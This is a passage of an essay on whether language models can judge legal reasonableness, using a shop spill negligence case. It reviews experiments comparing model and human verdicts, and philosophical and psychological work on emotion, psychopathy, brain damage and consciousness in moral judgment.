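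A machine judging the spill might likewise write that 25 minutes was too long, yet excuse the same 25 minutes in a shop with a different owner. Its written reasons could meet every criterion on an expert's list, and the owner who lost could not tell from them that her identity had changed the verdict.

Even an explanation that improves predictions could be an accurate summary that the model composed after the verdict, not part of the process that led to it. The method still partly answers Sheppard's worry that nobody could confirm whether a learning system was reasoning as the test requires. A court could rerun the spill case with another owner's name and compare the verdicts, but it can't do that with a jury, which hears a case once and usually gives no reasons.

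## How language models' verdicts on reasonableness compare with people's

A researcher can put a case to a language model thousands of times, whereas a court can't repeat a jury trial with one fact changed. Arbel built an experimental method on this, repeating three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts with separate sessions of several language models in place of the human participants. He collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, which he could compare with people's answers in the original studies.

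### Simulated people in three experiments

Arbel saw two problems with simply asking a model whether someone was careless. The model was trained on legal texts, so it might repeat doctrine without having learned how lay people judge. Models also tend to give the answer a question seems to suggest. If a model sees two versions of a story side by side, it may treat them differently only because the comparison implies it should.

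Arbel's solution was to show the model only one version of a story per session. He used a developer's interface, where sessions have no memory of each other, so the model couldn't adjust its answer to fit those it had given elsewhere. He then focused more on the difference between versions than on the scores themselves. Suppose a model has learned from court cases to be hard on shops, and adds three points to every rating of carelessness. Those points are added whether most shops take the precaution or hardly any do, so subtracting one average from the other removes them.

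In his main runs, he also told the models to answer from the perspective of particular people instead of their own. One was a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leaned Democrat.

These safeguards leave gaps. Subtraction removes a memorised level but not a memorised relationship, so a model trained on Jaeger's article could still have learned from it that people care more about common practice than about cost. Including in a story the fact that 90% of people take a precaution also suggests that the figure matters, even if the model sees no other version in that session. Jaeger's human participants received the same hint. Arbel acknowledges that he can't completely rule out leakage or the possibility that the model gives the answer the question seems to invite.

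Arbel's negligence experiment repeated Jaeger's. For consent, he used a study by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers in which a customer buys a product only to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the product to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about the product, passing off a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the clerk lies only about the points. Sommers's participants thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, but they also thought he had consented more fully in that case. Arbel chose the study partly because legal doctrine implies the opposite, that consent is weakest where the lie matters most.

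The table shows how much the average rating changed for people and for models playing assigned characters. The negligence scale has 21 points and combines the verdict with the participant's confidence in it. The other ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Change in the story | Rating | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, not 10% | Negligence | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | Negligence | +1.1 (not significant) | +4.41 |
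| The lie is about the points, not the product | How much the lie mattered | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| The lie is about the points, not the product | How far the customer consented | +1.04 | +0.35 |

The models' ratings moved in the same direction as people's in every row, and common practice affected both more than cost did. Textbooks on negligence emphasise cost, so Arbel infers that the models learned from the way people discuss carelessness. This is less clear from the ratings the models gave without assigned characters, which common practice moved by 8.50 points and cost by 6.75. That gap is much smaller, so the lay pattern depends partly on telling the models to play lay people.

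Arbel offers two explanations for the models' greater sensitivity to cost. The models may have absorbed some doctrine after all, or people may care slightly about cost and Jaeger's experiment was too small to detect it. The second explanation can hardly explain the whole difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the human effect runs from −0.35 to 2.56, well below the models' 4.41.

People and language models can agree on which of two cases involves more consent and still differ on whether there was consent. Both rated the customer's consent higher when the clerk lied about the points than in the other version, but people's average rating was 4.72, above the middle of the scale, while the models' was 2.42. If a court had to decide whether the customer had consented, people's ratings would probably support "on balance, yes" and the models' ratings "no".

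Arbel's third experiment, based on research by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, looked at rating levels directly. In the scenario, a consumer is promised there will be no fee, then finds that the fine print allows a $2.99 charge for every payment. Participants rated how far he had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. All eight models rated enforcement highest and fairness lowest, as lay people had. Legally trained participants had produced the same order, so the order doesn't show which group the models resemble more. Measured by the distance between average ratings, five models were closer to the lay people and three to the legally trained group, a split that could easily arise by chance.

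Arbel concludes that the models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than at estimating how much it matters. In the spill case, a model might correctly predict that people will judge the shop more harshly if a customer had reported the puddle, which could help a lawyer decide which facts to stress. But a court that wanted to know whether the report turns 25 minutes from acceptable to careless would need the size of the effect, and the models made some effects two or four times as large as they were for people and another only a third as large.

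### Twenty-five reasonable amounts

Patel and colleagues compared language models' and people's estimates of reasonable amounts. They asked 26 models, all from 2024 or 2025, only for reasonable amounts. They asked about half of their 500 human participants for reasonable amounts and the rest for ideal ones, to see whether models' answers that differed from people's leaned towards the ideal. The questions included all thirteen from Tobia's original survey.

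For each of 25 questions, the researchers tested whether the models' answers differed from people's in spread, overall distribution, and direction (whether they tended to be higher or lower). After correction for the number of tests, spread differed on 20 questions, distribution on 23, and direction on 19. Only two questions, one about delays to a building project and one about a co-worker's inappropriate comments, showed no difference on any test.

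Most of the differences in direction were moderate, as measured by how often a randomly drawn model's answer was larger than a randomly drawn person's. On four questions, the same group's answer was larger at least 80% of the time. The models' answers usually fell within the range of people's, which is why Patel and colleagues conclude that models do a fairly good job of tracking human judgments. They add that on no question were the typical answers "wildly divergent". That is hard to accept for the first row of this table, which gives the median answers to some of the questions with the clearest contrasts.

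| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant in order to remove them | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a typical police traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on additional safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

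Patel and colleagues suggest that the models favour governments and corporations, though the pattern is not consistent. Compared with people, the models tended to set a lower limit on what a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, and tolerated fewer data breaches at a technology company. The researchers call the finding of bias preliminary and note that they did not design the questions to detect it.

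The models may have recalled some of their answers from the law. Federal immigration law sets a period of 90 days for removing someone once a removal order is final, and the models' median answer was also 90. Almost all the models said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a tenant's home, the period set by statute in several American states. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that the answers to their questions exist in the training data, but these legal figures are obvious candidates for two of them. The instructions also told participants and models to imagine making the judgments "in a legal setting for a legal purpose", which would encourage anyone who knew a legal figure to give it, though most of the 500 people presumably didn't know one.

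The landlord question also shows how uniform the models' answers were. Reasonable notice is a standard, so how much is required might depend on circumstances such as a burst pipe, but the models answered as if it were a rule. For the demonstration permit, the typical distance of an answer from the median was $75 among people and zero among models, most of which answered $50. But models disagreed more than people did about immigrant detention, where the typical distance was 60 days among models and 8 among people, and about how far a used car's odometer may be wrong.

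Uniformity is useful to a court because two shops that leave the same puddle for the same time should get the same verdict. But twelve jurors who start with different ideas of a reasonable delay have something to discuss, and one of them may raise a relevant fact the others missed. If twelve copies of a model all started with the same estimate, there would be much less reason to look further, and any error in that estimate would affect every case the model decides.

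Different models can still disagree sharply. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. This suggests that which company's model a court uses could sometimes matter more than the facts of the case, although the experiment tested recommendations rather than verdicts on reasonableness.

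Patel and colleagues also compared the models' judgments with those of different demographic groups. They treated each group's 25 answers as one profile and scored its similarity to the models' profile, with 1 as a perfect match. The models were closer to men than to women, to white respondents than to others, to people of 45 and over than to younger ones, and to graduates than to people with less education. The education gap was the largest, at 0.706 for graduates and 0.687 for the rest. All four gaps were statistically significant, but the researchers calculated significance from thousands of simulated pairings, and with enough pairings even a trivial gap becomes significant. The human groups differed reliably from each other on only three questions.

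A small average lean could still matter if it occurred mainly in cases where groups disagree most. Patel and colleagues mention research suggesting that men and women may differ over whether a mistake about consent to sexual touching was reasonable, and that Black and white people may differ over police stops. Their survey covered how long a typical traffic stop should take, not whether a particular officer had treated a driver reasonably, so it provides little evidence about disagreements over conduct.

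The same limit applies to the study as a whole. It compares the spread of models' answers with the spread of people's on short questions with almost no context. There were no facts to vary, so the study can't show whether a model would change its answer for the right reasons. The models also had to answer without reasoning, which gave them no opportunity to reconsider their first answers. People didn't reflect much either, taking under seven minutes on average for the whole survey, or about 16 seconds per question.

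### Models as judges and jurors

Researchers have also given models whole cases to decide. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that others had run on 31 American federal judges. The case was a simulated war crimes appeal, and its versions varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

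In a later experiment, human judges and language models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner suggested that this strength may also be a weakness. He said law students are rigid in the same way and asked whether we would want them to be judges.

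Arbel's models judged more like lay people than like a textbook, which seems to conflict with these results, but his task was different. Judges have precedent and choice-of-law rules to follow, whereas a juror applying the reasonable person test has little such guidance. Arbel's models also gave more weight to cost, the factor that textbooks favour, when he did not ask them to play lay characters. Perhaps models tend to follow legal doctrine where it exists, and judge more like lay people where it doesn't or when the prompt asks for a lay person. No experiment described here tests this directly.

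Sympathy can also influence models in some settings. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compared models with published results for people on two biases. The models showed a smaller halo effect than people, meaning that a single favourable trait did less to improve the whole impression of a person. They showed a larger virtuous victim effect, which is the tendency to think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged. Such a model might give less weight than jurors would to a shop owner's standing in the community, and accept the account of the customer with the broken hip too readily. Results varied considerably between models and between runs.

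The largest simulation of jurors, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), is about criminal cases. Wu used GPT-5.4 to write 500 controversial cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed, and twelve juror profiles ranging from very conservative to very liberal. Twenty models played the jurors and produced more than 400,000 verdicts. Wu varied the defendant's background and whether the defendant made an emotional statement to the jury.

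Depending on the model, the statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of comparisons. It made verdicts harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models, though never by more than 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 15. Simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds were opposite to their own, and their politics strongly affected how severely they judged.

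Wu finds similar patterns in earlier research on human jurors, but the comparison is loose because no human participants judged the same cases. For example, studies of people have measured how many jurors stick to their first impression of a case, whereas Wu compared verdicts with and without the statement. The juror profiles also partly determine the result about politics. One describes a liberal juror as "likely to emphasize defendant rights", so a model that then judges leniently may only be following its instructions. A lawyer who used such a simulation to prepare for trial might learn more about the profiles than about the real jury.

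Wu's jurors voted separately, whereas real jurors have to discuss the case. In October 2025 the University of North Carolina's law school held a mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deliberated together about a 17-year-old Black student accused of robbery. UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025) reports that they acquitted him, although the judge in the real case behind the mock trial had convicted the defendant. One trial can't show whether models are generally more lenient, and the disagreement alone doesn't show who was right.

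### Predicting a crowd and judging the conduct

A model can accurately predict what people would decide and still be wrong about the case. When Arbel prompts a model to set aside its own perspective and answer as a 61-year-old woman would, the task is to predict her answer. Patel and colleagues asked the models themselves what was reasonable, which is closer to asking for a judgment, but scored the answers by how well they matched people's.

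The difference between predicting people's answers and judging what is reasonable matters most when a model and people disagree. An answer of 90 days is wrong as a prediction of what people call a reasonable time to detain an immigrant, because the median person said 10. Counting answers can't show whether 90 days is right as a judgment. That would take an argument about what the government needs the time for and what detention does to the person detained. Similarly, a model that predicted the public's answer perfectly would reproduce any mistake the public made.

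Some legal standards require only a prediction of what people think. The test in consumer protection law is whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, and Arbel counts this among the standards that are about what ordinary people believe or understand. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission was reviewing its rules on "Made in the USA" labels and relied on a consumer survey that was about 25 years old. Consumers simulated by a language model could have provided a cheap first estimate of whether attitudes had changed. That estimate would have needed checking, because a model reflects the attitudes in its training data, which also go out of date. Arbel adds that predictions become less reliable as the group becomes more specific.

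Likewise, if a legal question is how people ordinarily use a word, a good prediction of their usage answers it. According to the University of Chicago Law School report, a federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though the outcome of the case did not depend on it.

Standards at the other extreme are meant to override popular opinion. Constitutional limits on searches protect people whom the majority might be happy to see searched, so a prediction that most people would approve of a search doesn't make it reasonable. Arbel thinks a simulation could still reveal a judge's choice of values, for example if the judge writes that no reasonable person would have felt coerced by the police but the simulation predicts that people would have.

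Arbel places negligence between the two, because it depends on both what a reasonable person would do and what such a person should do. On that view, a court could treat a prediction about the spill as evidence, much as it does custom. He suggests that American courts adapt their procedure for court-appointed experts so that both sides learn which model and prompt the judge used and can propose alternatives. The shop's lawyer could then ask whether the prompt mentioned that the clerk was looking after someone who had fainted.

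The prediction will help least in the cases that most need a judge. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 52% of people would call the shop careless. That settles the case for the customer on the deflationary reading, but on the moral reading it shows only that people disagree, and the court still needs a reason to decide for one side. Posner said in his lecture that in cases this close he would want a human to toss the coin, "so we can argue about it."

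## Whether moral judgment needs emotion

A juror who pictures the customer lying on the wet floor with a broken hip will probably feel sorry for her and may feel angry with the shop. A machine can return a verdict on the same facts without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything. Many philosophers and psychologists think this matters, but their reasons differ, and so do the implications for the machine.

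The causal claim is that emotions cause people's moral judgments. Even if that is true of humans, a machine might reach the same verdicts another way. The constitutive claim is that emotion is part of what a moral judgment is. On this view, someone who calls the shop careless without feeling any disapproval has not made a moral judgment, and an unfeeling machine could agree with the jury in every case without making any moral judgments. The learning claim is that nobody could learn to judge well without emotions, because emotions teach people what matters. If so, an unfeeling machine should give bad verdicts, and researchers can check whether it does.

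### Hume and Haidt

David Hume gave the classic case for sentimentalism, the view that morality rests on feeling rather than reason, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He asked readers to examine a wilful murder and find the fact that makes it wicked. He argued that they would find motives, intentions and a death, but no wickedness until they noticed their own disapproval. By the same reasoning, an inspector could record everything about a shop floor, down to the size of a puddle, without finding carelessness among the facts. Hume also argued that moral judgments move people to act, whereas reason alone never does.

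Hume's murder argument shows that something has to be added to the facts, but that might be a standard instead of the sentiment he had in mind. Nobody can find the illegality of a parked car by examining the car either, yet it depends on a parking rule and not on anyone's feelings. The argument from action matters more for the clerk, who has to mop, than for a court, which only has to decide whether she should have.

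Hume also thought that only some feelings count toward a moral judgment. People care more about their friends than about strangers, so he required them to correct their feelings by taking a point of view they could share with others. A juror who knows the shop's owner would have to discount her sympathy for him.

Taken strictly, the constitutive claim implies that jurors too tired to feel anything by the end of a long trial have stopped making moral judgments. Some later sentimentalists avoid this implication. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard proposed, roughly, that to call an act wrong is to think it would make sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it. A tired juror can think that without feeling resentment. A machine might be able to as well, if it can understand resentment without ever having felt it.

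The psychologist Jonathan Haidt defends a version of the causal claim. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argues that moral reasoning usually comes after the judgment and doesn't cause it. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and using contraception. People say at once that this is wrong, then cite dangers the story rules out, and many stand by their verdict when they run out of reasons. Haidt thinks that people seldom change their minds by reasoning privately, but that what one person says can trigger a new intuition in another. On this account, jurors discussing the spill influence one another mainly by getting each other to see the case differently.

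A language model that first answers "careless" and gives an explanation only when asked follows the same order without feeling anything. If Haidt is right, the shop's owner also has less reason to prefer a jury's explanation to a machine's, because both may have been composed after the verdict.

Experiments that try to change people's verdicts by inducing an emotion have given the causal claim only weak support. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt reported in 2005 that hypnotically induced disgust made moral judgments harsher. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the experiments on disgust in 2015, they found a very small average effect, which disappeared after they corrected for unpublished results. Studies of people with unusual emotional responses provide better evidence.

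### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation and a lack of guilt and empathy. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared it to colour blindness, because his patients could repeat moral words but seemed not to understand them. The learning claim could explain this. According to *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, children learn that hitting is bad by associating it with the victim's distress, which they find unpleasant. A child who didn't find the distress unpleasant would not learn this.

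In 1995, Robert Blair tested psychopaths' moral understanding with a task developed for children. The researcher describes a wrong and asks whether it would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. The philosopher Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three accept talking in class if the teacher permits it, but reject hitting even if the teacher permits it.

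*Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes Blair's participants as psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder. They often failed to distinguish the two kinds of wrong, but they erred on the strict side and tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, no matter who allowed them. This is a strange mistake for people supposedly blind to morality. However, the sample was small, and patients in their position may have wanted to sound strict.

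Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task, designed to make strategic answers harder. Total psychopathy scores did not predict performance, but some components did. *Rational, emotional, or both?* likewise found that different components relate to moral decisions in contrasting ways, which may explain why studies of psychopathy often conflict.

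Someone who sorts wrongs correctly knows the difference between them but may not care about it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which some participants said what they themselves found acceptable and others said what society would accept. The results suggest that psychopathic traits are related to both kinds of judgment.

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, came closer to the kind of case negligence law deals with. They had 20 psychopathic prisoners and 25 others rate acts in 48 short stories from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable). The stories varied in what the person intended and what happened.

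| Act | Psychopathic prisoners | Other prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intended and caused | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Harm intended but not caused | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Harm caused by accident | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| No harm intended or caused | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The groups differed only in how they judged accidents. That difference was on the edge of statistical significance when the researchers compared participants, though it was much clearer when they compared stories. In one of the accident stories, a woman puts white powder from a container labelled "sugar" into a friend's coffee, and the friend dies of poisoning. Ordinary people tend to judge such an act somewhat wrong even if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Young and colleagues think that ordinary people are reacting to the victim's suffering, and that the psychopathic prisoners reacted to it less.

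By the standards of negligence law, the psychopathic prisoners did not obviously judge worse. Someone who could not have known about a danger was not careless, however terrible the result, so the prisoners' leniency in these stories brought them closer to the legal answer. In the shop case, however, a customer had reported the puddle, and the experiment can't show whether psychopathic jurors would also excuse a shop that ignored a warning.

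Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, reviews the wider search for a moral deficit in psychopaths and calls the evidence "at best quite mixed, and at worst non-existent." One meta-analysis of 25 brain-scan studies found no reduced activity in the amygdala, the region Blair emphasises, but an earlier one that included 16 of the same publications did find a reduction. Sackris suspects that researchers are looking for something that doesn't exist, because people judge moral questions with the same general capacity they use for other questions. He is writing about psychopaths, but if he is right, there is also less reason to think a machine would need a special moral faculty or set of moral emotions.

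Evidence from young people gives the learning claim somewhat more support. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, an article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits have a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with such traits. The adults may have matured, or they may have become better at giving acceptable answers. If they have matured, a lack of emotion may slow moral learning without preventing it.

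### Brain damage in adults

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, is needed for normal social emotions such as compassion and guilt. People who damage it as adults have already learned right from wrong, so studying them tests the causal claim rather than the learning claim. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six such patients with 12 healthy people and 12 who had damage elsewhere in the brain. The six had generally normal intelligence and knew the usual moral rules, but their bodies responded abnormally weakly to disturbing pictures.

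The participants considered 50 scenarios. The patients gave normal answers when the scenario involved no moral question or when the harm was impersonal, as when someone diverts a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five. The groups differed on some of the 21 scenarios in which the participant would have to harm someone directly.

In eight of those 21, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, nearly everyone in the comparison groups and all the patients said no. The other 13, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people, drew mixed answers. On these, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.70 times those of the healthy group and 5.38 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If half the healthy group's answers had been yes, for example, an odds ratio of 4.70 would mean that about 82% of the patients' answers were yes.

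A separate group of people rated the acts in both sets of personal scenarios as equally emotional. Yet the patients rejected abandoning the baby as firmly as anyone else did. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on the moral rules they still knew, which gave a clear answer in that case but conflicted in the harder ones. This is evidence that emotion plays a role in some human judgments but isn't necessary for all of them. The patients' answers to the hard cases weren't necessarily mistakes, since a utilitarian would say that the injury had improved their judgment. The researchers also asked "Would you…?", so the patients may partly have been predicting what they would do.

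Other researchers have since found the same pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several such studies, including some of patients with other frontal injuries or a form of dementia. In research by Moretto and colleagues, described in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin showed a weaker emotional response to a dilemma were more willing to endorse harm for the greater good, and the patients endorsed it without showing such a response first. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite effect in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. These patients were more emotionally aroused than other participants and approved of sacrificing someone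 less often.

Less emotion does not always mean more calculation, though. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers unusually often, even though accepting would leave them better off. *The role of social cognition in decision making* therefore casts doubt on altered emotional responsiveness as a sufficient explanation. Koenigs and colleagues had suggested in 2007 that the same injury could produce both results, because such patients feel less for others but have trouble controlling their anger when provoked.

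*Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) used more ordinary settings, such as a restaurant meal. Its nine patients judged accidental harms normally but were unusually lenient about failed attempts to harm. All nine rated a failed attempt to hurt someone as more acceptable than hurting someone by accident. Most people would call this a plain error, so the loss of emotion does seem to have made judgment worse here.

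It is also nearly the reverse of the prison study's finding that psychopathic prisoners were lenient about accidents and normal about failed attempts. Researchers describe both groups as lacking social emotion, yet the groups made different errors, so neither shows how an emotionless judge in general would decide. The evidence from brain damage is also uncertain for cases like the spill. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* concludes that these patients rely mainly on outcomes and judge both accidents and failed attempts abnormally. A juror who did that would blame the shop because the customer broke her hip, and excuse an equally careless shop where nobody fell.

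### Psychopathic robots

In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh drew on the link between emotion and morality to argue against building robots that merely follow moral rules. He wrote that robots lack the consciousness, mental states and feelings that emotions require. He thought designers could only program them with rules, and that the resulting robots would be dangerous and would resemble psychopaths, who know the rules but aren't moved by them.

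The comparison leaves out how the human cases came about. A person with ventromedial damage has lost one part of a mind that developed with it, and the remaining parts have to manage without it. Psychopathy usually begins much earlier, but it still occurs in a human brain, which normally relies heavily on feeling for others to learn how to treat them. An engineer can build a machine that has some other means of giving weight to a customer's safety from the start, much as a bat finds its way by echoes without the difficulties of a person who has gone blind.

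Psychopaths are also dangerous partly because of what they want. In the research behind *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, people with strong psychopathic traits reported threatening and bullying others and using force to get money or goods. A machine that decides negligence cases has no desire for money or goods. Coeckelbergh could answer that a robot without greed may still hurt people if it pursues any goal with no regard for them. That worry is serious for robots that act, including the military robots he mentions, but less serious for a machine that only delivers verdicts, because its verdicts can be checked.

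The evidence on psychopathy also makes the analogy a poor argument against machine judges. Psychopaths behave badly much more consistently than they make bad moral judgments. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that people with high levels of these traits differed from others in what they would choose to do, but not in what they judged to be right. If a rule-following machine were like a psychopath, we might trust its judgment about the spill even if we didn't want it to run the shop.

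Coeckelbergh did not conclude that people should give up on moral robots, because he thought future robots might learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. That they would only appear so did not trouble him much, since people also rely on appearances to judge whether others have feelings. A convincing appearance may be enough for a companion robot. But telling the injured customer it was sorry would not make a machine more likely to decide her case correctly.

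### What could do the work of a feeling

Another reply is that a machine could have something that serves the same function as an emotion. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, holds that a moral machine must have empathy, but she describes empathy largely by what it does. The machine must recognise that others have needs and beliefs of their own, and it must be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack when it rushes to help. It might use sensors to detect signs of stress in someone's posture or voice.

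In the spill case, sympathy keeps a juror's attention on the customer, so she doesn't treat the broken hip as only a financial loss. Indignation responds more specifically to the staff's failure to act after someone warned them of the danger. A machine could learn to count an ignored warning heavily against a shop and so reach the same verdict as an indignant juror. But a fair juror's indignation fades when she hears that the clerk was holding up a person who had fainted. The machine would also have to give the warning less weight in response to the right facts, so its designers would still face the relevance problem.

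Some researchers doubt that knowledge can replace emotion. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits affected judgments about causing fear in others, and it argues that reasoning about what words and rules mean cannot produce a moral response without the appropriate emotion. That may be true of people, but a machine could replace emotion with a learned weight that acts just as quickly, rather than with reasoning about rules.

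A defender of the constitutive claim will say that this lets the machine reach a verdict without making a moral judgment. Whether that is right depends on what an emotion is. If an emotion is any state that plays the right role in judgment, the machine has one. If an emotion has to be felt, the objection is about consciousness, which is a separate requirement. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, on whom Coeckelbergh draws, treats emotions as judgments that things beyond a person's control matter to her own flourishing. A machine with nothing at stake could not be indignant in that sense. But courts exclude jurors who have a personal stake in a case, which suggests that good judgment doesn't require one. Nussbaum could reply that a good juror counts the welfare of strangers among the things that matter to her, and that a machine would have to imitate this kind of concern.

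An unfeeling judge might even be better, because emotions also distort judgment. DeBaets points out that designers can build machines that never act out of greed, lust or revenge. She quotes the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that fear and hysteria push soldiers towards crimes and that machines need not have these emotions. In the spill case, a gruesome description of the fracture might lead jurors to blame the shop more, although it has no bearing on how careful the staff were. In Posner and Saran's experiment, a sympathetic defendant swayed human judges but not GPT-4o.

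A machine without feelings can still be biased, however. Some language models judge victims even more favorably than people do, presumably because they learned from sympathetic writers. Language models also suggest that a computer may be able to share in moral meaning by drawing on other people's emotions, although Stahl thought it would need its own. A model can learn from people's writing what made them indignant or forgiving, without having those reactions itself. The patients with ventromedial damage did something similar when they rejected abandoning the baby, using moral knowledge they had gained while their emotions still worked.

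Reactions borrowed from human writing are less help in new situations. When a shop first switches off its cleaning robot to save electricity and someone slips, jurors can react afresh, but a model has no written accounts of how that feels to draw on. A developer also can't claim that a model has inherited the benefits of human feeling but not human partiality, because both come from the same text. To train the partiality out, she would need moral judgment to decide which reactions to keep, such as anger at an ignored warning, and which to remove, such as extra blame for a gruesome fracture.

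## Whether a moral judge must be conscious and a moral agent

Some philosophers think a moral judge must be conscious. They would deny that a machine that felt nothing could judge the shop, even if it gave the ignored warning and the broken hip their proper weight. Others think a moral judge must be a moral agent, and many of them also think that only conscious beings can be moral agents.

"Conscious" has two meanings in this debate. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as when someone feels pain. Access consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block named in 1995, means that information is available to the rest of the mind, for example to memory and reasoning. A juror with a headache is phenomenally conscious of the pain. If she knows that a customer reported the puddle, and can use that fact to answer a question, contradict another juror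 or change her vote, she is access conscious of the report. An argument that a judge needs one kind of consciousness doesn't show that it needs the other.

### Symbols in a locked room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines an English speaker locked in a room with a large rule book. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. The man knows no Chinese, but he uses the rules to choose his replies by the shapes of the characters alone, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. Searle argues that a program only specifies how to manipulate symbols by their form, and that manipulating them this way isn't enough to understand what they mean. He concludes that no machine understands anything merely because it runs the right program.

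Someone could push the spill case under the door. The man would send back the characters for "careless, because a customer had warned the staff" without knowing that the case was about a shop. Searle grants from the outset that the answers are as good as a person's, so his argument gives no reason to expect the room's verdicts to differ from a jury's. It bears on whether the room reached its verdict by moral reasoning. If he is right, nobody in the room ever considered what the shop owed its customers. (Stahl's argument about meaning ends in a similar place, though he got there from Wittgenstein.)

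In a passage from his article quoted in Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Searle says that machines can obviously think, since people are machines that think. He adds that an artificial machine might think too if it reproduced the causes at work in a brain, perhaps with different chemistry. He objects only to the idea that the program is enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* therefore overstates his scepticism when it attributes to him the view that no machine, however complex, will have a mind. On his view, an artificial judge is possible, but running a language model on an ordinary computer isn't enough to produce one.

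The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either, so perhaps the man, the book and his notes understand it together. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say he might be hosting a second mind whose thoughts he can't reach. Nobody can settle this by reading the man's answers, because both sides expect them to be the same.

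Many of Searle's opponents are functionalists. They hold that a state is a belief because of what causes it, how it combines with other states and what it leads to. To believe that the floor is wet is, roughly, to be in a state that wet floors tend to cause and that makes a person tread carefully or fetch a mop. If they are right, a silicon system could have beliefs as long as its parts were organised in the right way.

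That condition is demanding, because a gigantic table with a reply to every possible case would give the right answers without reasoning about any of them. A system can therefore give the right answers without having the right organisation. Functionalists also disagree about which machines have it. Gudmunsen thinks that many artificial systems already have states that function as beliefs and intentions. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), also takes a functionalist approach but concludes that existing systems have no mental states and so can't act intentionally.

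### What consciousness does

Neil Levy bases his argument on what consciousness does, not on what it is like. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), he argues that people can think flexibly only by combining information from many separate brain processes, and that this requires consciousness. Without consciousness, a person can't check an act against everything else she knows and cares about, so she can't be fully responsible for it. Sheppard quotes Levy's claim that real flexibility in behaviour and reasoning "is dependent on consciousness".

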